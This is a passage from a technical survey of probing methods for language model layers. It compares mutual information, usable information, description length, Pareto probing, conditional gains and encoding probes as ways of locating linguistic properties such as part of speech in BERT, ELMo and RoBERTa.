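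The next premise is that the language model computes the vector from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. By the data processing inequality, which limited what a whole layer can contain in the earlier discussion of presence, the vector can't contain more information about the property than the sentence does:

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

The last premise is that every contextual vector is unique. There are infinitely many possible vectors for each sentence that a model could process, so two different contexts should essentially never produce exactly the same one. In principle, someone could then work back from the vector to the sentence, so the vector can't contain less information either. Together the premises give

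$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

Looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is then "nonsensical", as Pimentel and colleagues put it, because the answer is known in advance.

The uniqueness premise was an assumption in 2020, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for decoders in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that a decoder with randomly chosen starting weights will, with probability one, give different prompts different final vectors for the last token, even after training. It follows that the full set of vectors at any layer also identifies the prompt. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's vectors. The proof doesn't cover encoders such as BERT, and a decoder's vector for a word in mid-sentence can identify only the text up to that word.

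If the premises hold for every layer above the word embeddings, the mutual information between a word's vector and the property rises at layer 1 of an encoder, where attention first brings in the rest of the sentence, and stays constant in the layers above. Any differences in probe scores between those higher layers must then come from how easily a probe of limited size, trained on limited data, can extract the property. When a part-of-speech score falls towards the top of BERT, the property has become harder for that probe to extract, but the mutual information hasn't fallen.

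The experiments in the same paper show how far real probes are from measuring mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in 11 languages. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's vectors and to 0.39 with fastText's. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the languages. Under their theory, BERT should never do worse, because its vector identifies the word and therefore the word's fastText vector. They attribute the results that contradict this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, so even these probes measured ease of extraction to some degree.

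Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. A lookup table solves the control task for every word seen in training, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though people learn vocabulary largely by memorising it. Hewitt and Liang had found that their multilayer probe often mislabelled names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, and took this as a sign that it combined cues in ways that don't reflect the model. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the multilayer probe was still more accurate overall. They accept that researchers may really want to measure how easily a property can be extracted, but point out that nobody had defined this rigorously for probing.

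### Usable information

A definition was already available from outside the literature on probing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text is useful to a reader who can't break the code. They therefore restrict the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed functions, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average error that any member of the family can reach:

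$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the function $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ after receiving $x$. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with receiving no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

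The example of "start" shows how usable information differs from mutual information. At layer 4, the part of speech depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can do no better than give each label a probability of one half every time. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the usable information is 0 bits. Layer 5 adds a number that lets the linear probe extract the full bit. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers, and so is the usable information for a family of probes with a hidden layer.

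Computation can thus create usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this in *Conditional probing* to answer the 2020 objection. They agree that mutual information can't distinguish the layers and conclude that it is the wrong target. A system that gave every sentence a unique serial number would have the same mutual information with the sentences' syntax as BERT has, without analysing any syntax.

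Linear probes extract more usable information from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2 for all five properties tested. Compared with the word vectors, layer 1 adds 0.20 bits for parts of speech and layer 2 adds 0.16. For dependency labels, the gains are 0.99 and 0.81 bits. Ranking the layers by accuracy gives the same order. Layer 2's lower score could still reflect a loss of word identity, so the paper reporting these results introduces conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds beyond a baseline.

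In their reply, Hewitt and colleagues do not name a correct family of probes. They describe the family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and concede that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory. The amount of usable information a layer has about parts of speech therefore depends on the family, and can differ between linear probes and probes with one hidden layer. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt adds that every result is a lower bound, since a better way of extracting the property may exist.

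Training is another reason the measurement can differ from the definition. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that when the family consists of neural networks, training may not find its best member. The definition also leaves out how many examples a probe needs, which is a large part of what most people mean by ease. Two of the objectors, Pimentel and Cotterell, moved in this direction in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), which revises mutual information so that processing can increase it.

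### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort of learning directly. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden vectors, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover all the labels. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, she needs few bits.

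Alice can't simply use a trained probe, because Bob doesn't have it. In the online code, she sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. She then uses that probe to compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels, $m$ words in the first block and $B$ blocks in all, the length is

$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \; \sum_{w \in \text{block } j} \big(-\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_w \mid h_w)\big)$$

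where $y_w$ and $h_w$ are the label and the vector of word $w$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks. The first block has no probe to help it, so each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits. After that, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.

Suppose a probe assigns one of four labels to each of 16 words. On layer A, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 after training on four words and 0.84 after eight. It learns more slowly on layer B, where the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5.

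| Words sent | Probe trained on | Bits, layer A | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nothing | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 5–8 | 4 words | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 9–16 | 8 words | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Total | | 14 | 24 |

Even if the two probes are equally accurate after training on all 16 words, layer A has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. Training removes units whose weights take more bits to describe than they save on the labels. On ELMo's layer 1, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 units in the first and 35 in the second when trained on real parts of speech, but 272 and 260 when trained on control labels.

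They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with this larger probe. Selectivity in the table is their part-of-speech accuracy minus their control-task accuracy, and the description lengths are for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Selectivity | Code for real labels (kilobits) | Code for control labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
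| 2 | 97.3 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

Layer 1 has the shortest code for real labels, so description length agrees with accuracy and disagrees with selectivity. Description length is also much steadier than accuracy. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while the code lengths kept their order across five seeds. Across ten probe designs, the online code took 87 to 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 107 to 116 for layer 2.

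The reversal under selectivity comes from subtracting the control score, and using code length instead of accuracy wouldn't remove it. Subtracting the real code from the control code gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, which would again rank layer 2 first. Voita and Titov avoid the problem by ranking layers on the real labels alone.

Results for other properties are less consistent. They tested seven edge-probing tasks on ELMo, and for five of them, including coreference, both codes were shorter at layer 1. For entity types, the variational code took 27 kilobits at layer 1 and 30 at layer 2, while the online code took 27 and 26. The two codes also gave conflicting results for relations. The paper's statement that layer 2 is worse for all tasks therefore holds only for the variational code. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, both methods still require choosing a probe family,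 because Alice and Bob have to agree on one before they start.

### Accuracy against complexity

All of these methods reduce accuracy and effort to one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue for showing the trade-off between them. Choosing a probe for accuracy alone amounts to ordinary work on building a good tagger. If simplicity is the only criterion, the best input is, oddly, often a one-hot vector (a list of zeros with a single one marking which word it is), because word identity is the strongest clue to part of speech and no other vector makes it easier to read.

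Pareto probing trains many probes of different complexity on the same vectors. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the optimal probes have an accuracy of 0.6 at complexity 0.2 and 0.8 at complexity 0.5. The hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. If a probe on another set of vectors reached the same best accuracy of 0.8 at complexity 0.2, the hypervolume would be 0.64.

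The paper measures the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix, or by the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, roughly its size). For multilayer probes, the measure is how many labels the probe can memorise in its training data after the labels are shuffled across individual words. By that measure, BERT's advantage over fastText in English depends strongly on the task.

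| Task | BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Naming a given dependency | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Full dependency parsing | 0.57 | 0.40 |

*Pareto Probing* concludes that researchers need harder tasks, because easy ones hide most of what context adds. This matters for layer maps too, since layers differ least on parts of speech. The study compared models only by their output vectors, so it did not revise any layerwise results. Applying its method to each layer could show that one layer is better for simple probes and another for complex ones, which a single score would hide. But with 50 probes for each frontier, the eight edge-probing tasks on BERT-large's 25 layers would require 10,000 probes.

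### Linear, multilayer or both

The ranking of ELMo's layers depended less on whether the probe was linear or multilayer than on the choice of score. Both kinds of probe were more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 for both of Hewitt and Liang's tasks. This is some reassurance for studies that used only one kind of probe, but ELMo has only two contextual layers, and the ranking could be less stable in a model with 24.

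A linear probe is the better default for comparing layers. It was far more selective for parts of speech without any tuning, and it tests the clear hypothesis that the property lies along fixed directions in the vectors. Attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying a vector by a matrix, so the next layer could in principle read anything a linear probe can, in one step. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose linear probes for similar reasons. They wanted to know what information is directly accessible, and stronger probes can reconstruct information that the vectors don't explicitly encode.

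A multilayer probe is better for testing whether a property is recoverable at all, since its failure is stronger evidence of absence than a linear probe's. It may also be necessary for properties that depend on pairs of words, as the results for dependency links suggest. But it needs a control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), multilayer probes scored 0.82 to 0.99 for the colour of an object in six models, and the control probes did equally well. A probe was counted as correct if the right answer was among its top ten, so favouring common colours may have been enough to score well.

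Reporting both a linear and a multilayer probe takes little extra work and can separate explanations that one probe can't. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports both for small models trained on artificial tasks. In one comparison the linear probe scored 0.804 and the multilayer probe 0.852, while in another the linear probe scored 0.560 and the multilayer probe only 0.525. A multilayer probe with enough hidden units can imitate a linear one, so when it scores lower, the cause is probably its training and not a lack of information in the vectors.

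The most useful plot for a layer map shows real and control accuracy for both probes, giving four curves. If the linear score rises between layers 4 and 5 while the multilayer score stays flat, the model has probably put existing information into a simpler form, as in the example of "start". If both scores rise, the vector may have gained information from the word's context. If only the control scores change, the layers differ in how easily a probe can recognise the word, and a resulting peak in selectivity is no reason to assign the property to a different layer.

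## Separating what a layer adds from what it inherits

The residual stream carries information from lower layers to higher ones, so a layer can have the best part-of-speech score without having computed any part-of-speech information itself. Researchers often try to correct for this by subtracting a baseline. Suppose a probe tags 90% of words correctly from the word embeddings, 97% from layer 4 and 96% from layer 10. Subtracting the embedding score gives gains of 7 and 6 points, a fairer measure of how much context contributes. But subtracting the same 90 points from every layer can't change their ranking.

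Subtraction also assumes that every layer still contains the information in the baseline. Layer 10 may have lost some information about word identity while gaining information from context, and a single score can't separate the loss from the gain.

### Giving the baseline back to the probe

Hewitt and colleagues dealt with this by letting the probe keep the baseline. Conditional probing trains one probe on a layer's vector $h_\ell$ joined end to end with a baseline vector $B$, usually the word embedding. It trains another on $B$ joined to a list of zeros, and takes the difference:

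$$\text{conditional gain}_\ell = \text{Perf}([B; h_\ell]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. Since both probes have $B$, the difference in their performance doesn't depend on whether the layer keeps or loses what the word embedding contains. If Perf is the negative of the probe's average error in bits, this difference estimates the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline. That information is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)$, the uncertainty about the property $Y$ that remains when a probe has only the baseline, minus $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h_\ell)$, the uncertainty that remains when it has both vectors.

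Hewitt illustrates the method with the word "record" and an imaginary layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one. Every other word gets a vector of zeros. For a sentence like "They record the record", the probes might perform as follows.

| Word | Correct tag | Embedding alone | Layer alone | Both joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | right | wrong | right |
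| record | verb | wrong | right | right |
| the | determiner | right | wrong | right |
| record | noun | right | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Subtracting the baseline from the layer's score gives −50 points, which suggests that the layer contains less information about parts of speech than the embedding does. But the conditional gain is +25 points, because the layer supplies the one tag that the embedding gets wrong.

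### Parts of speech in the upper layers of RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo and the 12-layer version of RoBERTa. They trained linear probes for five properties: 17 coarse part-of-speech tags, a finer set of English tags, dependency labels, entity types and sentence sentiment. The table shows the gains in bits for two of these properties in RoBERTa, calculated from their reported probe errors.

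| Layer | Part of speech, baseline subtracted | Part of speech, conditional | Dependency label, baseline subtracted | Dependency label, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.763 | 0.812 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

The part-of-speech gain falls by 20% between layers 4 and 12 when the baseline is subtracted, while the conditional gain falls by only 3%. Conditioning has a smaller effect on dependency labels, where it reduces the fall from 14% to 10%, and it hardly changes the curves for entity types and sentiment.

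The best layer for parts of speech moves from 4 to 8, but the conditional gains for layers 4 to 10 are all within 0.002 bits of one another, and differences this small may be noise. For example, adding the word embedding can't in theory make the best possible probe worse, yet it raised the error for entity types at layer 8 from 0.168 to 0.171 bits. It is safer to conclude only that part-of-speech information from context stays accessible from about layer 4 almost to the top.

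The effect on accuracy is also small. Accuracy drops from 97.6% at layer 4 to 96.9% at layer 12 for probes on single layers, and from 97.7% to 97.5% for probes that also have the word embedding.

Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's layer 1 beats layer 2 on parts of speech because it makes words easier to identify. Conditioning on the word vectors cuts layer 1's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so their explanation accounts for about half of the lead. Layer 1 is still ahead, whereas layer 2 ranks higher by selectivity.

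### Why conditioning moves the map

The difference between the two kinds of gain has a simple form. Subtracting one definition from the other cancels the baseline's own error and leaves

$$\text{conditional gain} - \text{baselined gain} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_\ell) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h_\ell)$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the word embedding still helps a probe that already has the layer's vector. In other words, it measures the part of the embedding's information that the layer has lost or made harder to extract. For parts of speech in RoBERTa, it is 0.008 bits at layer 4 and 0.045 bits at layer 12. (The gaps in the table are 0.001 smaller because the two baseline probes, trained separately, had slightly different errors.)

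Nearly all of the apparent decline towards the top of RoBERTa is therefore a decline in information that the word embedding can supply. For entity types, the same quantity rises only from 0.003 to 0.006 bits, so conditioning corrects almost nothing. Conditioning will change a map most when a word's identity largely predicts the property and the model's upper layers make that identity harder to read.

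A linear probe can still miss some of what a layer adds. Suppose a layer contained only a flag meaning "not this word's usual tag". For "record", which is usually a noun, the flag should change the prediction from noun to verb, but for a word that is usually a verb it should do the opposite. A linear probe adds the evidence from the two vectors, so the flag shifts the prediction toward the same tag for every word. A probe with a hidden layer could combine the two vectors correctly.

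The baseline does not have to be the word embedding. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) studied a transformer trained on Othello moves, using a baseline that summarized where the players had placed discs but ignored later flips. A linear probe on layer 5 identified whether a square was black, white or empty 74.5% of the time, but joining the layer's vector to the summary lowered the summary's accuracy by 0.1 points. The layer therefore added nothing to the baseline, and the probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model tracks the board. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the vector from layer 6 added 18 points.

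The size of a conditional gain also depends on how much there is to gain. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated scientific studies, then tested them on data that revealed less about a hidden quantity they had to infer. The conditional gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that a linear probe could gain from the model's full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The vectors supplied about 95% of the possible gain in both cases.

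The uncertainty left by the embeddings limits how much any layer can add. For one property on one dataset, this limit is the same for every layer, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect comparisons between properties. RoBERTa's best conditional gain is 0.87 bits for dependency labels and 0.23 bits for parts of speech, but the embeddings leave 1.47 bits of uncertainty about dependency labels and only 0.34 bits about parts of speech. The best gain is therefore 60% of the remaining uncertainty for dependency labels and 68% for parts of speech.

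### Gains over the layer below

Conditional probing with the word embedding as the baseline still credits layer 8 with everything that layers 1 to 7 worked out from context and passed on. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore replace the fixed baseline with the layer directly below. Writing $A$ for a probe's accuracy, the local gain is

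$$g_\ell = A([h_\ell; h_{\ell-1}]) - A(h_{\ell-1})$$

To compare tasks with different total gains, they turn this into a share:

$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{\max(0, g_\ell)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, g_k)}$$

The expected layer in Tenney and colleagues' study also weights layers by how much each improves probe performance, but its probes also use all the lower layers. Here a probe uses at most two adjacent layers.

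Kunz and Kuhlmann tested pairs of tasks that have the same format but should differ in difficulty. One pair is tagging words used as their most frequent part of speech and tagging words used as a less frequent one. The other is finding a word's parent in the dependency tree and finding its grandparent, the word the parent depends on. For this second pair, the probe predicts the position of the parent or grandparent relative to the word. In "it wanted a fresh start", the parent of "fresh" is "start", one place to the right, and its grandparent is "wanted", two places to the left. They expected less frequent tags and grandparents to emerge in later layers than most frequent tags and parents.

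The experiments used seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, and probes with 64 hidden units trained on data from 1,000 sentences per language. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Measure | Usual tag | Unusual tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with the best accuracy | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Layer with the largest conditional gain over layer 0 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
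| Layer with the largest local gain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of gains from layer 1 | 24% | 35% | 20% | 16% |
| Share of gains from layers 1 to 3 | 76% | 77% | 67% | 61% |

Ranking by best accuracy puts both pairs in the expected order, parents before grandparents and usual part-of-speech tags before unusual ones. Ranking by share of the gains does this only for parents and grandparents. The first three layers contribute a smaller share of the gains for grandparents, so more of the information about grandparents emerges later. For parts of speech the order is reversed, and unusual tags gain more from layer 1 than usual ones do.

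The reversal is not very secure. Over layers 1 to 3 the averages for the two kinds of tag differ by less than a point, and four of the seven models show the expected order. Layer 1's share for usual tags ranges from zero in the German and Turkish models to 44% in the Finnish one. Kunz and Kuhlmann call the results unstable across models, which differ in training data as well as language. Usual tags are also easy to predict from layer 0, so their total gain is small and a little noise can change each layer's share of it a lot.

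The evidence that the early layers contribute most is more convincing. The first quarter of the model accounts for 61% to 77% of the gains in each of the four tasks, even though accuracy keeps rising until about layer 6 in three of them. The formula probably understates the early layers' share because it sets negative gains to zero but keeps positive ones, so random upward fluctuations count as gains for the upper layers even where the true curve is flat.

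This is compatible with the finding in *Test Harder than You Train* that BERT's lowest layers did worst on unusual tags. Even if layer 1 brings the largest single improvement, later layers can score higher by adding several smaller ones.

Joining adjacent layers made little practical difference. Using the plain difference $A(h_\ell) - A(h_{\ell-1})$ instead changed the shares by an average of 5.6 points for parts of speech and 3.9 for parents and grandparents. A reader can therefore estimate local gains from the slope of any published accuracy curve, without training new probes.

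Local gains can count the same information twice. If information becomes hard to read at layer 5 and easy again at layer 6, the recovery counts as a new gain at layer 6. This can happen because the residual stream can carry information through a layer in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The shares also don't record losses, so a property that disappears after layer 3 can have the same shares as one that lasts to the top layer.

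### Three readings of one curve

The measures can point to three different layers of the same model. Here are invented part-of-speech accuracies for a model with six layers.

| Layer | Alone | Joined to layer 0 | Joined to layer below | Conditional gain | Local gain | Share of local gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | | | | | |
| 1 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 12 | 4 | 25% |
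| 3 | 93 | 94 | 93 | 14 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 92 | 95 | 94 | 15 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 90 | 96 | 93 | 16 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 6 | 87 | 94 | 90 | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy is highest at layer 3, conditional gain at layer 5 and local gain at layer 1. Contextual information accumulates up to layer 5, but from layer 4 onwards the model loses information about word identity faster than it gains context, so accuracy falls.

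For a tagger built from one layer's vectors, layer 3 is the best choice, or layer 5 if the tagger can also use the word embeddings. Local gain is the most relevant of the three measures to the pipeline hypothesis, because a tagger's position in a software pipeline is where it adds the tags, regardless of how long they remain available afterwards. A claim that parts of speech come before syntax should therefore hold for local gains, and peaks in accuracy are weaker evidence for it.

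### Probing only what a layer writes

In a transformer there is a more direct way to exclude inherited information, which is to subtract the layer's input from its output:

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$$

A layer's update is the sum of what its attention and MLP add to the residual stream. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on these updates to recognise patterns such as ABBA, as in "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". The training and test sequences had no words in common, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising words. Accuracy was highest on middle-layer updates, where a similar probe for word identity did worse.

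The study did not test linguistic properties. A high probe score on a layer's update also doesn't prove that the layer computed something new. In Qwen3-8B, the study's main model, the updates of the outer layers tended to point in directions already present in the residual stream. A layer that strengthens an existing part-of-speech signal would score well, even though the information was already there. With a linear probe, comparing $[h_{\ell-1}; \Delta_\ell]$ with $h_{\ell-1}$ would not show whether the information is new, because that pair contains the same information as $[h_{\ell-1}; h_\ell]$ and so gives the local gain again.

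Probing a layer's attention output separately gives some idea of how much the layer inherits. *Model Internal Sleuthing* probed attention outputs in BERT and newer decoders for a word's dictionary form and its inflection. At nearly every depth, the probes identified both less accurately from attention outputs than from the full residual stream. For dictionary forms in the middle layers, accuracy was about 0.2 to 0.4 from attention outputs, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream. Much of a middle layer's score for word identity therefore seems to come from information that the layer's attention does not add, although its MLP may add some of it.

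### Reconstructing vectors from linguistic features

Conditional probing controls for whatever the researcher puts in the baseline, but it predicts one property at a time, so it can't show how much of a hidden vector reflects syntax and how much reflects vocabulary. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an encoding probe, a ridge regression that reverses the usual direction by predicting the hidden vector from linguistic features.

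Its error is the unexplained variance, where $\hat{h}$ is the predicted vector and $\bar{h}$ the average one:

$$UV = \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

To measure what a set of features $S$ contributes, the researcher removes it from the full set $F$, fits the regression again and calculates the increase in error:

$$\text{contribution}(S) = UV(F \setminus S) - UV(F)$$

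Suppose the error at some layer is 0.60 with all the features, 0.64 without syntax, 0.75 without vocabulary and 0.85 without either. Syntax uniquely explains 0.04 of the variance and vocabulary 0.15. Removing both raises the error by 0.25, so either set can explain the remaining 0.06. An ordinary part-of-speech probe could rely on this shared part, and its results wouldn't show this.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to each layer of BERT-base, using about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. Their syntactic features were part of speech, dependency label, word depth, tree depth, word position and sentence length. They represented vocabulary with fastText's context-free word vectors. Removing vocabulary consistently raised the error more than removing syntax, but removing syntax always raised it too. They conclude that correlation with vocabulary can't fully explain why probes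 find syntax in BERT.

That conclusion depends on how well the fastText vectors represent a word's identity, and they may not represent it well. A linear probe on these 100-dimensional vectors got only 62.8% of part-of-speech tags right, whereas Tenney and colleagues' probe got 89% from BERT's own embeddings. The datasets and probes differ, but a gap this large suggests that the fastText vectors leave out a good deal about each word. Some of the contribution credited to syntax could come from word identity that the vectors miss, or from word position, which BERT receives as input and which is only loosely a syntactic feature.

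The comparison between vocabulary and syntax also depends partly on how many numbers represent each. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 in a speech model, the vectors' contribution fell to 57% of its original value. With 10 numbers, it fell to 29%. They therefore advise caution in ranking different kinds of features and put more trust in comparing the same features across models. By the same logic, comparing one set of features across layers should be more reliable than comparing two sets at one layer.

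The encoding probe can reveal properties that an ordinary probe can read but that account for very little of a vector. In a speech model trained further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds in the top layers. Yet removing the phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction of those layers, because speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variance. But the encoding probe doesn't separate what a layer adds from what it inherits. If layer 2 writes a word's part of speech into the residual stream, that information can still help to reconstruct layer 10.

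A regression like this adds up separate contributions from the word and from its part of speech, but a model may also encode something specific to the combination. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this by averaging the vectors for each word in each grammatical class, such as "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb, and splitting each average into parts:

$$M(i, c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i, c)$$

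Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is the part word $i$ shares across classes, and $\beta(c)$ is the part class $c$ shares across words. The remainder, $\gamma(i, c)$, is specific to word $i$ in class $c$. In all six transformers tested, the remainder grew across the layers and contained information about the class beyond $\beta(c)$.

This part can grow without the model learning special facts about "walk" as a verb. Houghton and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks on artificial languages with no such word-specific effects, and 45% of the networks still developed a measurable remainder, compared with about 5% expected by chance. An encoding probe that only adds word and class features will miss this remainder whatever its cause, so it may understate how much grammatical class contributes to the upper layers.

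## Testing whether the order of layers is real

To argue that BERT encodes parts of speech before coreference, researchers usually reduce each task's curve to one number, such as its peak layer or expected layer, and sort the tasks by that number. Reducing a curve to one number can put a task in the wrong place, and the sorted list can match the classical order by chance. Both problems affect the evidence for the pipeline hypothesis.

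### What an average layer hides

Equal mixing weights put BERT-large's centre of gravity at layer 12, and partly equal weights pull it toward that layer. Suppose tasks A and B both weight layer 20 most heavily. Task A spreads 80% of its weight evenly over all 25 layers and adds the other 20% to layer 20, so its centre of gravity is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.6. Task B spreads only 20% evenly and adds the other 80% to layer 20, which gives 18.4. A layer map based on centre of gravity would place the tasks almost five layers apart, even though their weights peak at the same layer.

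The expected layer's sensitivity to the last score is easier to understand after rearranging its formula:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{S_L - S_\ell}{S_L - S_0}$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the score of the cumulative probe that can use layers 0 to $\ell$. The last score, $S_L$, appears in every term. In the earlier four-layer example, lowering $S_L$ by 0.01 moved the expected layer by 0.21, while lowering $S_2$ by the same amount would move it by only 0.08.

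The formula also shows how much random error to expect. If every score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the expected layer is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{S_L - S_0}\sqrt{(L-\bar{E}_\Delta)^2 + (\bar{E}_\Delta-1)^2 + L - 1}$$

Voita and Titov's accuracies for ELMo's two layers changed by 0.10 and 0.17 points between two random seeds, so 0.1 points is a plausible value for $\sigma$. The table applies this value to the BERT-large results of Tenney and colleagues.

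| Task | Expected layer | Gain from context (F1 points) | Approximate error (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 8.8 | 0.24 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 18.0 | 0.12 |
| Entity types | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.43 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 15.2 | 0.13 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 15.8 | 0.12 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.7 | 0.11 |

The gap of 0.4 layers between parts of speech and constituents has an error of about 0.27, so it could easily be noise. The gap between semantic roles and coreference, which is three layers higher, is far too large to be explained by errors of this size.

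### Vectors of different lengths

Mixing weights can also mislead because a layer's influence on the mixture depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its vectors. Suppose layer 0's vectors have length 1, layer 1's have length 10, and the best mixture draws equally on both. The probe will learn weights of about 0.91 and 0.09, since 0.91 × 1 and 0.09 × 10 are nearly equal. The centre of gravity is 0.09, which suggests that the probe barely uses layer 1. If the researcher first rescales all the vectors to the same length, the weights become equal and the centre of gravity is 0.5.

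*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* compared vector lengths across the layers of XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns by predicting words in a shuffled order. In samples of 500 tokens, XLNet's word embeddings were far shorter than the vectors of its other layers. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but the high weight on them may only have compensated for their short length. BERT's vectors vary much less in length, so the problem is probably smaller for the original pipeline study.

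Rescaling solves only part of the problem. A layer may still need a high weight because it encodes part of speech in a few small numbers among many large, unrelated ones. The residual stream also makes neighbouring layers similar, so weight can often shift between them with almost no loss of probe accuracy.

The paper's preferred solution is to measure each layer separately by description length. It reports compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. For dependencies in BERT-base, compression rises from 5.99 at layer 0 to 15.25 at layer 8, then falls to 11.06 at layer 12. The centre of gravity is only 6.5, close to the middle of the model, because even the layer with the lowest compression has substantial weight. Subtracting the lowest value from every layer first, as Tikhomirova and Wulff do with their scores, moves the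 centre of gravity to 7.0, still one layer below the peak.

### Ten sentence tasks in BERT

Besides the edge-probing study, the best-known evidence for an order in BERT's layers comes from Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base for ten tasks from SentEval, a collection of tests for sentence vectors. The last column of the table lists every layer whose accuracy is within one point of the best.

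| Task | Category | Best layer | Accuracy (%) | Layers within a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 |
| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 |
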